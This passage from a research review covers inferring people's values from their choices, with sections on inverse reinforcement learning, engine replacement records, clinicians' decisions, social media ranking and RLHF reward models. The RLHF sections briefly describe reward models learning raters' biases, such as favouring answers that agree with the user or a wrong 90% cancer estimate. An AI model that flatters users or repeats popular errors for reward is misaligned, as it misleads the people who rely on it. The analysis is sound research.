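No published study seems to have repeated either task with models from 2026. Recent studies mostly test what language models choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026) reports that models which reason before answering tend to maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 99% of trials where the gamble had a higher expected value than the safe option, and in 3% where it had a lower one. The older GPT-4o mini took it in 83% and 54%. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o followed expected value about equally closely when choosing for itself and when predicting people. If newer models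 also predict others from their own way of choosing, they may still expect people to be more rational than they are, but nobody can tell this from the models' own choices alone.

Models don't choose consistently in every setting. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between standard and premium products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to pick the premium product when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure, such as a treat, rather than a practical need. People's choices shift in the same direction. But the researchers' theory of human choice predicts that this framing makes the chooser less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. In the ten models where they could measure these changes, only 26% of model-prompt combinations showed both.

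Language models can also infer a preference from choices that barely reveal one. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, they told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone who wants more money would choose this way, so the choices are no reason to think people favour Tenits. When the models made their own choices, they still favoured the currency people had picked. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it also stated that people tend to treat the two currencies differently. Still, the result suggests a model's near-human ranking of sweets may not carry over to choices described in other ways.

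### Agreement when both observers are wrong

If human judges expect too much rationality, an algorithm can agree with them completely and still misattribute values. Suppose someone chooses €50 for certain over an 80% chance of a concert ticket. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, this person gives the 80% chance a weight of 0.61. If they value money and tickets in proportion to their price, the choice shows only that the ticket is worth less than €82 to them. A judge who expects a milder distortion might assume a weight of 0.70 and wrongly conclude that a ticket worth €75 to this person is worth less than €71. An algorithm that also assumes 0.70 will make the same mistake and pass a test based on the judge's answer, while an algorithm with the correct weight will fail.

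Adding more judges doesn't help if they all share the assumption. The average of a thousand judges' answers would be a very precise estimate of what people believe about the person, and the algorithm with the better planner would look even worse by comparison.

Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models, one to behave as people expect and the other to behave as people do. The first might suit an engineer who wants an assistant to interpret requests as another person would. An IRL observer needs the second for its planner, because the inference depends on how people really choose. Agreement with human judges measures only how well a model matches people's expectations, although it can still expose an absurd result. For example, few judges would agree with an algorithm that concluded that Beth took the detour because she hates the cafe.

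### How far familiarity helps

One objection is that sweets, gambles and shocks are unlike the situations in which people normally judge one another. Most people have walked past something tempting or found a shop closed, and judges in the second experiment thought of temptation for Alice and the closed noodle shop for Beth without prompting. People are also fairly good at predicting someone's next choice from their earlier ones.

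In everyday life, people get much better feedback on their predictions of what others will do than on their inferences about what others value. A colleague who has seen someone take a doughnut at lunch on most days will usually be right that the person will take one tomorrow, and will be able to see it happen. If the colleague then gives the person doughnuts as a birthday present, the person will probably say thank you even if they would rather have had something else, so the colleague may not discover the mistake.

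Familiarity helps most with mistakes that people recognise, such as giving in to temptation. Few people have a word for neglecting a base rate, but a judge who makes the same mistake as the person being judged can still infer what that person wants. For example, a patient who neglects the base rate may overestimate the chance of illness after a positive test and accept treatment. A judge who overestimates it by the same amount will correctly infer how much the patient wants to be cured. A judge who works out the true chance, and assumes that the patient did too, will greatly overestimate how much the patient wants a cure. A language model that calculates the probability correctly could make the same error unless it also considers what the patient believed.

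Judging others by oneself works only to the extent that the two people are alike. Jern and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Orhun and Urminsky in which people's own opinions of political candidates influenced their estimates of how others viewed those candidates, even when the others had voted differently. A judge who loves doughnuts may therefore understand why someone stopped at D2 and still overestimate how much that person likes doughnuts.

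Evans and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They list alternatives to human judgement as a priority for further work, because they want systems that can help where values are complicated and people's choices may be far from optimal. Judges also have the least experience to draw on in those situations.

Researchers could measure how accurately people judge what someone else wants. The walkers on the map and the people choosing sweets were hypothetical, so there were no real preferences to check the judgments against, and the studies could compare judges only with models. The ten people who played Hong and colleagues' landing game had a known goal, because the game showed them where to land. Judges could watch these flights with the landing pad hidden and guess its position. Their errors would show whether they allow for a pilot who misjudges gravity or assume that the pilot meant to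 crash where the craft came down.

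## Recorded behaviour outside the laboratory

Researchers who study decisions outside the laboratory can't set the goal or the odds. A bus company's logbook, a hospital database or a list of clicks records what people did and some of the circumstances, but not what they wanted or what they expected to happen. Economists, medical researchers and computer scientists who work with such records make different assumptions about both.

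### Engine replacements in Madison

Economists have inferred rewards from sequences of real choices since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. "Discrete" means that the chooser picks from a short list of actions, and "dynamic" means that they take later consequences into account. In 1987 John Rust applied the method to Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. The state was the mileage since the last replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles. Rust wanted to infer how Zurcher weighed the cost of a new engine against the rising cost of running an old one.

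The method rests on two equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) × ln Σ exp( β·Q(s, a) )

Q is the value of taking action a in state s, including everything that follows. V is the value of arriving in a state before the manager sees that month's random bonuses, which no one else can see. The probability of each action follows the Boltzmann formula, with Q as the value of the option. V is higher than the best Q because the manager can take the other action whenever the bonuses make it the better choice. For example, with β = 1 and two options worth 0.85 and 0, V is about 1.21.

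A program estimates the costs by searching for those that make the recorded replacements most probable, solving the two equations again for each candidate. Rawat and Rust show that maximum causal entropy IRL, in which the chooser likes to be unpredictable, leads to the same equations. The reward for unpredictability equals the average value of the unseen bonuses that the chooser collects in the economists' model. The same choices can therefore come from someone who wants to vary their actions or from someone who responds to facts missing from the record.

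Rust fitted the model to 104 buses twice, with different discount factors. The costs below are in units fixed by setting β = 1.

| Assumed monthly discount factor | Cost of a new engine | Extra monthly running cost per 5,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 9.8 | 0.0026 |
| 0 | 7.3 | 0.070 |

For a manager who looks ahead, even a small monthly saving can justify replacing an engine, because it adds up over many years. A manager who considers only the current month would need a much larger saving. Assuming this second kind of manager therefore gives an estimate of the running cost 27 times as high from the same logbook. The model of a manager who looks ahead fits the logbook clearly better. The data could rule out extreme short-sightedness, but Rust set the discount factor of 0.9999 himself instead of estimating it.

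### What the estimates assume

With 90 levels of mileage and two actions, even an endless logbook would yield only 90 independent numbers, the chance of replacement at each level. But there could be 180 unknown rewards, one for each action at each level, and Zurcher's beliefs about future mileage add thousands more unknowns. Rawat and Rust show that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability trivially fits any behaviour. If Zurcher replaced 2% of engines at some mileage, replacing would get a reward of ln 0.02, or −3.9, and keeping would get ln 0.98, or −0.02. With β = 1, V is then ln(0.02 + 0.98) = 0 in every state, so the future never matters and the model reproduces the record exactly. But these rewards mix what Zurcher cares about with what he expects to happen later, so predictions based on them would be wrong if a manufacturer started selling longer-lasting engines.

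Economists usually make three assumptions to get a single answer:

- People's beliefs match the true frequencies of events, an assumption called rational expectations.
- The researcher knows the discount factor.
- The researcher knows the reward for one action in every state, or can write all the rewards as a formula with few unknowns, as Rust did.

If the first assumption is wrong, the observer mistakes the effect of a false belief for an unusually strong desire, as with the patient who misread a positive test. Some newer methods learn directly from recorded sequences of states and actions, without estimating the probabilities of events. According to Rawat and Rust, these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations.

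The third assumption can also be wrong without any sign in the data. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read serial fiction. The study sets the reward for leaving the story at zero. If someone's choices imply that another chapter is worth 0.5 more than leaving, the chapter gets a value of 0.5. But if leaving would feel like a loss of 1 because the reader is hooked, the same choices mean the chapter is worth −0.5.

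A researcher who knows the rewards can use choices to infer beliefs. Anderson and colleagues did this in 2025 with professional tennis players, reasonably assuming that a server cares only about winning the game. They argue that the players' suboptimal serving comes from distorted beliefs about how well each direction of serve works. Recovering rewards and beliefs together requires restrictions on both, such as formulas with few unknowns. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant. Like Amin and Singh's earlier result, this requires the observer to know how the person plans.

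Field experiments can test these assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study in which Todd and Wolpin fitted a model to a control group and accurately predicted how a treatment group would respond to a policy. A failed prediction would have shown that something in the model was wrong, but the successful one supports the rewards, beliefs and planner only jointly, not individually. Rawat and Rust add that economists and computer scientists have done little to distinguish people who optimise badly from those with false beliefs.

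### Describing how clinicians decide

Medical researchers have tried to make that separation by fixing the rewards. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, divide everything that produces a decision into two parts. The investigator sets the first part, which can include how bad a wrong diagnosis is, and estimates the second from behaviour. Ordinary IRL is the special case in which the second part contains only the reward function. Jarrett and colleagues instead estimate three features of the clinician:

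- Flexibility is the willingness to depart from a default, such as a clinical guideline, when another action has a higher value. A completely inflexible clinician always follows the default.
- Optimism tilts beliefs about how the world works towards those that promise better results. At zero the clinician's beliefs are neutral, and below zero they are pessimistic.
- Adaptivity is the ease with which the clinician's beliefs change. A clinician with low adaptivity avoids situations in which new evidence would be surprising.

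The method was first tested on simulated diagnoses. Half of the patients were ill, and each test was right 70% of the time. The clinician could order another test, which lost 1 point, or announce a diagnosis, which earned 10 points if correct and lost 36 if wrong. After two positive results the chance of illness is 84%, and after three it is 93%. A neutral, adaptive clinician waited for the third positive result.

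Two biased clinicians stopped after the second test. The optimistic one thought the tests were more informative than they were. The one with low adaptivity read the evidence correctly but needed less of it before deciding. Ordinary IRL treated both as rational, so it underestimated how much they cared about mistakes. For the optimistic clinician, it estimated that a wrong diagnosis was 2.7 times as bad as a correct one was good, and for the other, 2.6 times. The true figure was 3.6. An assistant that used those estimates would accept too many wrong diagnoses. Jarrett and colleagues' method distinguished the two clinicians, but it was given the true rewards. With those rewards fixed, it would have to explain an early diagnosis as a bias even if the clinician really did care less about mistakes.

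Jarrett and colleagues applied the method to clinicians' decisions about whether to order an MRI scan. They used six-monthly records of 1,737 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running research study. They deducted 1 point for each scan and awarded 2.5 points once the clinician was more than 90% certain of the patient's condition.

| Patients | Estimated optimism (0 is neutral) |
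|---|---|
| All | 0.26 |
| Carriers of the ApoE4 risk gene | 0.0017 |
| Women | 0.0011 |
| Over 75 | 0.0004 |

Jarrett and colleagues conclude that clinicians are less optimistic about patients at higher risk, in line with medical knowledge. Another possible explanation for the same scans is that certainty is worth more than 2.5 points for some patients and less for others. The study's protocol also schedules many of the scans, so clinicians often did not make the choice. Jarrett and colleagues describe their estimates as an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour and make no claim about what clinicians think. A reader could use the table to decide which groups of patients to look at more closely, but it does not prove that anyone's judgement was biased.

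### When the record omits what the doctor saw

The clinician may also have had information that the investigator lacks. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two treatments. Treatment A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for the rest. The doctors measure blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the database doesn't include the measurement. An observer using IRL sees apparently similar patients receive B 75% of the time and A 25%, and concludes that B is better for all of them and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes.

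With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula assigns B a value ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than A's for every patient. An assistant that acted on this would give B to everyone, including the quarter who need A. A planner that allows for biases could make things worse by attributing to the doctors a systematic error they don't make, such as a habit of overlooking something. This differs from most of the errors described so far, which mistake a bias for a value.

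Dynamic discrete choice allows for unseen information through its random bonuses, but the standard version assumes that they are independent from one month to the next. A patient's unrecorded condition can last for days and influence every decision. Benac and colleagues therefore ask how much unrecorded information each patient's case would have to contain for the doctors' choices to look close to optimal. Their method has two phases:

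1. Fit one reward function to all the cases by ordinary IRL, using only the recorded information.
2. Freeze that reward function. Then give each case its own adjustments to the rewards, and search for small adjustments that make the recorded actions look nearly optimal.

In the second phase, the reward for action a in case n, when the recorded observations are x, is

rₙ(x, a) = r(x, a) + Σ K(x, μₖ) × zₙ,ₖ,ₐ

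The points μₖ are typical combinations of recorded observations. K is close to 1 when x is near μₖ and falls towards 0 as x moves away. z is the adjustment to action a near μₖ. In the blood pressure example, a patient with low pressure would need a positive adjustment for A or a negative one for B. The sum of the absolute values of z measures how much information may be missing. The shared reward function is frozen so that the adjustments explain only what the recorded information cannot.

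Benac and colleagues first tried the method on simulated journeys with a known hidden cause. When one hidden fact decided whether the traveller turned left or right, ordinary IRL matched 67.9% of the actions at the junction, and the adjustments raised this to 99.6%. The adjustments had an average size of 1.2. When one hidden fact controlled two turns, the size was 1.1, and when two separate facts controlled them, it was 2.7. The size therefore depended more on the amount of hidden information than on the number of decisions it affected. In a cancer treatment simulator, hiding progressively more of the patient's condition increased the size from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65.

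The researchers then used hospital records of 1,684 intensive care stays by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, the clinicians could give intravenous fluid, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. The researchers hid some of the recorded variables and compared the results.

| Information given to the method | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched after adjustment | Average size of adjustment |
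|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

The doctors made the same decisions in all three rows. They look less consistent in the first two only because the researchers removed information. This result supports the warning about blood pressure with real data. Adding weakly predictive variables made almost no difference, so the measure doesn't just count missing columns.

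The match of about 90% is weaker evidence because the method was fitted to the same decisions it matches. For each stay, it could adjust 120 numbers, one for each of four actions near each of 30 points, while an average stay contains about 60 recorded decisions. A penalty keeps most of the 120 numbers close to zero, but the match still doesn't show that the method could predict a new patient's treatment.

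The remaining 5.63 does not have to come from missing information either. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are nearly optimal, so a doctor who gives too much fluid out of habit would produce the same kind of adjustments as one who noticed something at the bedside. They acknowledge that trusting the doctors is a prior belief, and that someone who trusts the database more could prefer the explanation that the doctor gave too much fluid. The two medical methods can therefore lead to opposite interpretations of the same surprising decision. Interviews or bedside notes could help decide between them if they show what the doctor knew at the time.

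### Impulses and considered preferences

Online platforms record far more behaviour than hospitals do, but recording more clicks doesn't show whether people are glad they clicked. In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) gives the chooser two reward functions, one impulsive and one considered. For a dieter choosing between a doughnut and a kale smoothie, the impulsive rewards are 1 and 0, and the considered rewards are −1 and 1. Resisting the doughnut takes effort, which carries a penalty of ψ times the impulsive reward that the dieter gives up.

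The doughnut is then worth −1 and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the dieter chooses the doughnut whenever ψ is above 2. Suppose ψ is 3 and the dieter orders today for tomorrow. If the impulsive side discounts tomorrow's reward by half and the considered side by a tenth, the doughnut is worth −0.9 and the smoothie 0.9 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.6, so the dieter orders the smoothie.

An assistant that observes only today's choices will keep doughnuts within reach. But if it removed them, the dieter could have the smoothie without any effort and get a value of 1 instead of −1. A model of the dieter as a planner with one stable reward function and perfect self-control cannot explain why having fewer options would help. Peysakhovich warns that IRL based on such a model can recommend changes that make people worse off. His own model implies that removing the doughnuts helps the dieter, but only, as he says, if the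 considered rewards are the true ones, which is a normative assumption.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan apply a similar division to social media. They model a platform whose operators sincerely want to make users happy but can observe only engagement, meaning how much people use the platform. If the next post has enough impulsive appeal, the user views it, whatever they would prefer on reflection. Otherwise, the user decides on reflection whether to stay or do something else.

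A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this matters. Each worthwhile post has a considered value of 2, and viewing any post takes time worth 1. The other posts have no considered value, but after the last worthwhile post, and after each post that follows, the user has a probability p of viewing another on impulse. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) posts to a visit.

| Feed | Worthwhile posts | p | Posts viewed per visit | Value of the visit to the user |
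|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More compulsive | 5 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More worthwhile | 8 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Very compulsive | 5 | 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

Both changes in the middle rows increase engagement by half, but one makes the user worse off and the other better off. A platform that treats viewing as evidence of preference can't distinguish them by the length of the visit. In the last row, a user who foresees the result won't open the app at all, so engagement eventually falls. This protects only users who can predict their own behaviour, and only after the feed has become worse than not opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whether more engagement is good for users depends on which features of the content produce it.

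### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected about ten tweets from the top of each person's personalised timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and about ten from a timeline that showed tweets from accounts the person followed, newest first. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about the emotions in each one, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

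Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological timeline. Of the political tweets in the personalised timeline, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%.

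The differences in preference are small, and people who join an online study may not be typical users. But each participant rated both timelines, so the comparison doesn't depend on differences between people. The results count against the assumption that ranking by engagement gives people more of what they say they want, at least for political tweets. The algorithm still did slightly better overall, so the results don't show that engagement is useless as evidence.

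The researchers also re-ranked the tweets by the participants' answers. These timelines contained less anger and hostility but tended to favour tweets that agreed with the reader's politics. Someone who replies to a hostile tweet and then says they don't want such tweets may have given in to an impulse, or they may want to know what their opponents are saying and not like to admit it. The audit shows that the two measures disagree, but it doesn't establish that either one is the person's real preference.

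People's actions sometimes conflict. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave people a tool for limiting their own future screen time, and those who received it used their phones substantially less. Someone with perfect self-control would have little use for such a limit. The paper uses an economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate depends on assuming that the plan is what the person wants and the extra scrolling is a mistake. Someone who thought that people plan too strictly and enjoy themselves too little could accept the same data and call the limit the mistake.

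## Ratings used to train language models

Social media users reveal preferences as a by-product of scrolling, but companies that train language models also pay people to state them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company turns these statements into a training signal in three steps:

1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. A program fits a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a number, so that the answers raters chose tend to get higher numbers.
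3. The company trains the language model to produce answers with high numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it behaved before.

The second step is IRL in which every choice has two options. With only two options, the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −β·( r(A) − r(B) ) ) )

where r(A) is the reward model's number for answer A. Developers usually give β the same value for every rater and every pair. The reward model therefore inherits the assumption that raters' errors are noise, which averages out with enough ratings.

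Suppose the prompt asks Gigerenzer's question about the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram. Answer A correctly gives 9%, and answer B gives 90%. If three out of four raters neglect the base rate and choose B, the fitted gap r(A) − r(B) is ln(1/3), or about −1.1. Adding a thousand raters who split the same way would only reduce the uncertainty in that estimate, and the language model would learn to tell patients 90%. The raters may all have wanted the accurate answer, in which case the higher reward for B attributes to them a value they don't hold.

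### How consistent real raters are

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in two published sets of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. They found pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% were. One person saw an AI system answer "Hello" three times with a greeting and an offer of help, and rated the answers 10, 50 and 100. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two similar requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

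The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange very different scores. They judged that in 25 of these the rater had no real opinion, as with the greeting, and that in 14 the rater formed an opinion on the spot from whatever stood out at the time. If they are right, many of these scores did not come from a settled reward function that a reward model could recover, which is close to Sugden's objection.

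Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistency isn't random. Random inconsistency would do limited harm, because the formula allows for it. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The scale may explain part of this pattern. Someone who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 can't differ from their own earlier ratings by 15 points, so severe raters will look consistent even if they rate carelessly. Removing inconsistent raters then removes lenient ones, some of whom may sincerely think the prompts are less harmful. The changed verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but not which verdict is right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce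 a better reward model.

Checking raters' consistency also can't reveal the errors that matter most for IRL, because a rater who neglects the base rate every time is perfectly consistent. To find such errors, a researcher has to look for features that raters reward but arguably shouldn't. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues did this with existing preference data and found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's views.

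Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions may also change what raters reward. The effect would cancel out over many ratings if each rater's state varied independently around the same calm average, but not if most raters were under strain for months. In that case, the reward model would learn it. They propose ways to test this but report no measurements.

### Lowering beta for suspect ratings

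Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the two-option formula but give each rating its own β. A language model acts as a detector. It reads the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The program then sets

β = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −k·(θ − D) ) )

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around θ. The program gives a rating almost full weight when β is near 1, but treats it as almost random and learns very little from it when β is near 0.

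Take the mammogram question with k = 10 and θ = 0.5. If the detector gives each of the three ratings for 90% a D of 0.9, their β is 0.018. If it gives the one rating for 9% a D of 0.1, its β is 0.982. Writing g for r(A) − r(B), the program looks for the g that makes the four ratings most probable, which means maximising

−3·ln( 1 + exp(0.018·g) ) − ln( 1 + exp(−0.982·g) )

The maximum is at a gap of about g = +3.6, compared with −1.1 when β was fixed at 1, so the reward model now ranks the correct answer first, although three out of four raters rejected it.

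The correction works only because β differs between the ratings. If all four had a β of 0.018, the fitted gap would be −1.1/0.018, or about −61. As with the doughnut and the salad, changing β equally for every choice changes only the size of the gap, so the wrong answer would still come first. The detector therefore has to judge the answer the rater chose, not just whether the question tends to mislead people. When Horter and colleagues gave all ratings of a question the same β, the resulting language model answered 9.4% of test questions correctly, about the same as with β fixed at 1. Judging the chosen answer raised this to 54.6%.

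They tested the method on two sets of questions that psychologists and computer scientists had designed to trigger biases. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, including base-rate neglect. CogBias has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases, after they excluded stereotyping. They reduced each question to two answers, one sound and one typical of the bias, and wrote the ratings themselves, normally three favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the sound answer. They fitted a reward model to these ratings and used it to train Mistral 7B, a small open language model. The table shows how often the trained model gave the sound answer on new CogBias questions.

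| Sound to biased ratings | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted for each rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before training, Mistral gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time. With β fixed, training on the biased ratings made it choose the biased answer almost always, and fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 instead made no real difference. With β adjusted, it gave the sound answer more often than before training, even though most of the ratings were wrong. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. On BRU, adjusting β gave a score of 49.2%, compared with 9 to 10% for fixed β. The 49.2% was about eight points above the untrained model's score, but with only 21 test questions this difference wasn't statistically significant. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, stayed about the same after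 the CogBias training.

The method worked better when the detector could reliably identify the biased answer. For the 21 biases in CogBias where the detector picked out that answer more than 85% of the time, the method improved on fixed β by more than 80 percentage points. For the four where the detector did little better than chance, the improvement was at most one point.

### What the beta results depend on

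These experiments used constructed raters rather than people. Real raters may agree on the wrong answer more completely than the constructed ones, who always included at least one dissenter in the main test. If all four raters choose 90%, no positive β will rank the correct answer first. Lowering β treats a bias as extra noise, so it can reduce the weight of a biased rating but can't account for the direction of the bias. A descriptive model of base-rate neglect could account for the direction, as subtracting 1.5 did for the doughnut by the till.

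The size of the fitted gap is also a poor measure of how much raters value one answer over the other. For CogBias, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, so β drops from 0.95 to 0.05 as D rises from 0.3 to 0.5. This nearly deletes every rating above the threshold. With these settings, the four mammogram ratings would imply a gap of about 14.6 instead of 3.6, although the raters and the detector's estimates are the same. Real training would stop well before a gap that large, but the choice of k should not affect the estimate of how much better an answer is.

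"Unbiased" in these data mostly means correct on a reasoning question. In one famous example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This can't be true, and anyone who asks the question presumably wants to know that. Other biases in BRU are less clearly mistakes. One is the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because of what they have already spent on it. Someone who finishes an expensive but disappointing meal may be making a mistake, or may dislike waste.

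The detector therefore supplies a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense. The formula for β doesn't specify which choices are mistakes, so that judgement comes from whatever the detecting model learned in its own training. The researchers also influenced the judgement by using 20 labelled examples of each CogBias bias to find where the detector got the direction backwards, and by choosing k and θ based on how well the results separated sound answers from biased ones.

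Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model override people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they allow this only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good answer for the Linda problem but not for Allais's gambles, where many people keep their choice after hearing the argument against it.

Another difficulty is that the method works best with a detector that reliably identifies biased answers, but a company with such a detector could train on its output directly and hardly need raters. On BRU, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking served as the detector and identified the biased answer in 98% of pairs. Ratings are most useful on matters of taste or value, where no detector has an answer key. Horter and colleagues haven't tested the method on such matters.

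### Judging a clip by its total reward or by regret

A rater who compares two chatbot answers usually sees both in full. In other uses of RLHF, raters compare short clips of behaviour that continues after the clip ends, such as a robot's movements. The developer then has to decide what the raters are comparing, and usually assumes it is the total reward within each clip.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that comparing clips by their total reward leaves out where each clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall in one clip and escapes a crash with only a scrape in the other. The scrape is penalised, but the first clip ends before the crash, so it has the higher total even though few people would call it better driving.

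Knox and colleagues propose that raters compare regret, the value lost by acting as the clip shows instead of in the best possible way. When actions have certain results, this is

regret = V*(start) − ( total reward in the clip + V*(end) )

V* is the value of a state to someone who acts perfectly from then on. To predict ratings, the developer replaces r(A) in the two-option formula with the negative of the regret.

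Suppose a walker receives a reward of −1 for each step and starts five steps from the goal, so V*(start) is −5. One clip shows the walker taking two steps towards the goal, which leaves three to go, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other shows two steps away from the goal, which leaves seven to go, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a developer who assumes raters compare totals expects an even split. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the clip of the walker approaching the goal.

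If raters do judge by regret, a program that assumes they compare totals can fit that 98% only by making each step towards the goal worth 2 more than a step away from it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this kind of mistake. On the same streets the mistake does no harm, since the walker still heads for the goal. But if a road closes and the only detour starts by leading away from the goal, the inferred reward function will give the detour a penalty that the raters never had in mind.

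Knox and colleagues asked people to compare clips from a delivery game on a grid. The regret model predicted their choices better than the total-reward model did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better play. They also proved that unlimited ratings given according to regret always identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, while unlimited ratings given according to total reward don't always do so, for instance when raters make no random errors.

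The regret model still makes a strong assumption about raters, that they know the best possible behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will be less true where raters lack expertise. The model also assumes that raters judge decisions and not luck, so they should disapprove of buying a lottery ticket even in a clip where the ticket wins. It treats the remaining errors as Boltzmann noise, which doesn't account for a rater who misreads the odds of a crash and so misjudges V* in the same direction every time.

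### Regret in language models

The choice between regret and total reward makes no difference for two complete answers to the same prompt. Both answers have the same V*(start) and nothing follows either of them, so their regrets differ by exactly as much as their total rewards. The choice does matter for unfinished reasoning and for conversations with several turns.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to partial chains of reasoning. They argue that people judge an unfinished solution by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. Their training method, RePO, scores a step by how much more likely the trained model is to take it than the original model was. It adjusts this score for how far the rest of the text departs from what the trained model would write.

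They compared RePO with five other methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. These included DPO, which uses the standard two-option formula, and KTO, which builds in the loss aversion of prospect theory. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers, a small Qwen model scored 55% after training with RePO, 52% with KTO and 33% with DPO. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, it scored 60% with RePO, 64% with KTO and 45% with DPO.

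These results are weak evidence of how people judge. The preferences used for training came from a synthetic data set or from whether a mathematical answer was correct, and language models judged the responses on these benchmarks. RePO and KTO also performed about equally well despite being based on quite different assumptions about raters, so a good score can't confirm either set of assumptions. Evidence that people judge by regret still comes mainly from games played on grids.

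### Raters' beliefs about the system

Under the regret model, raters assume that the system will act perfectly after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters instead judge a clip by what they think the system can do. Its example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland.

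Suppose the cliff road is worth 10 if the car gets through and −100 if it falls, and the inland road is worth 6 (these numbers are invented). A rater who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road by 4. A rater with the same values who expects the car to fall 10% of the time values the cliff road at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and so prefers the inland road by 7. A program that assumes this second rater expects perfect driving will explain the preference by valuing the inland road at 17. Once the car drives well, it will keep taking the slower inland road, even though the rater would then prefer the cliff road.

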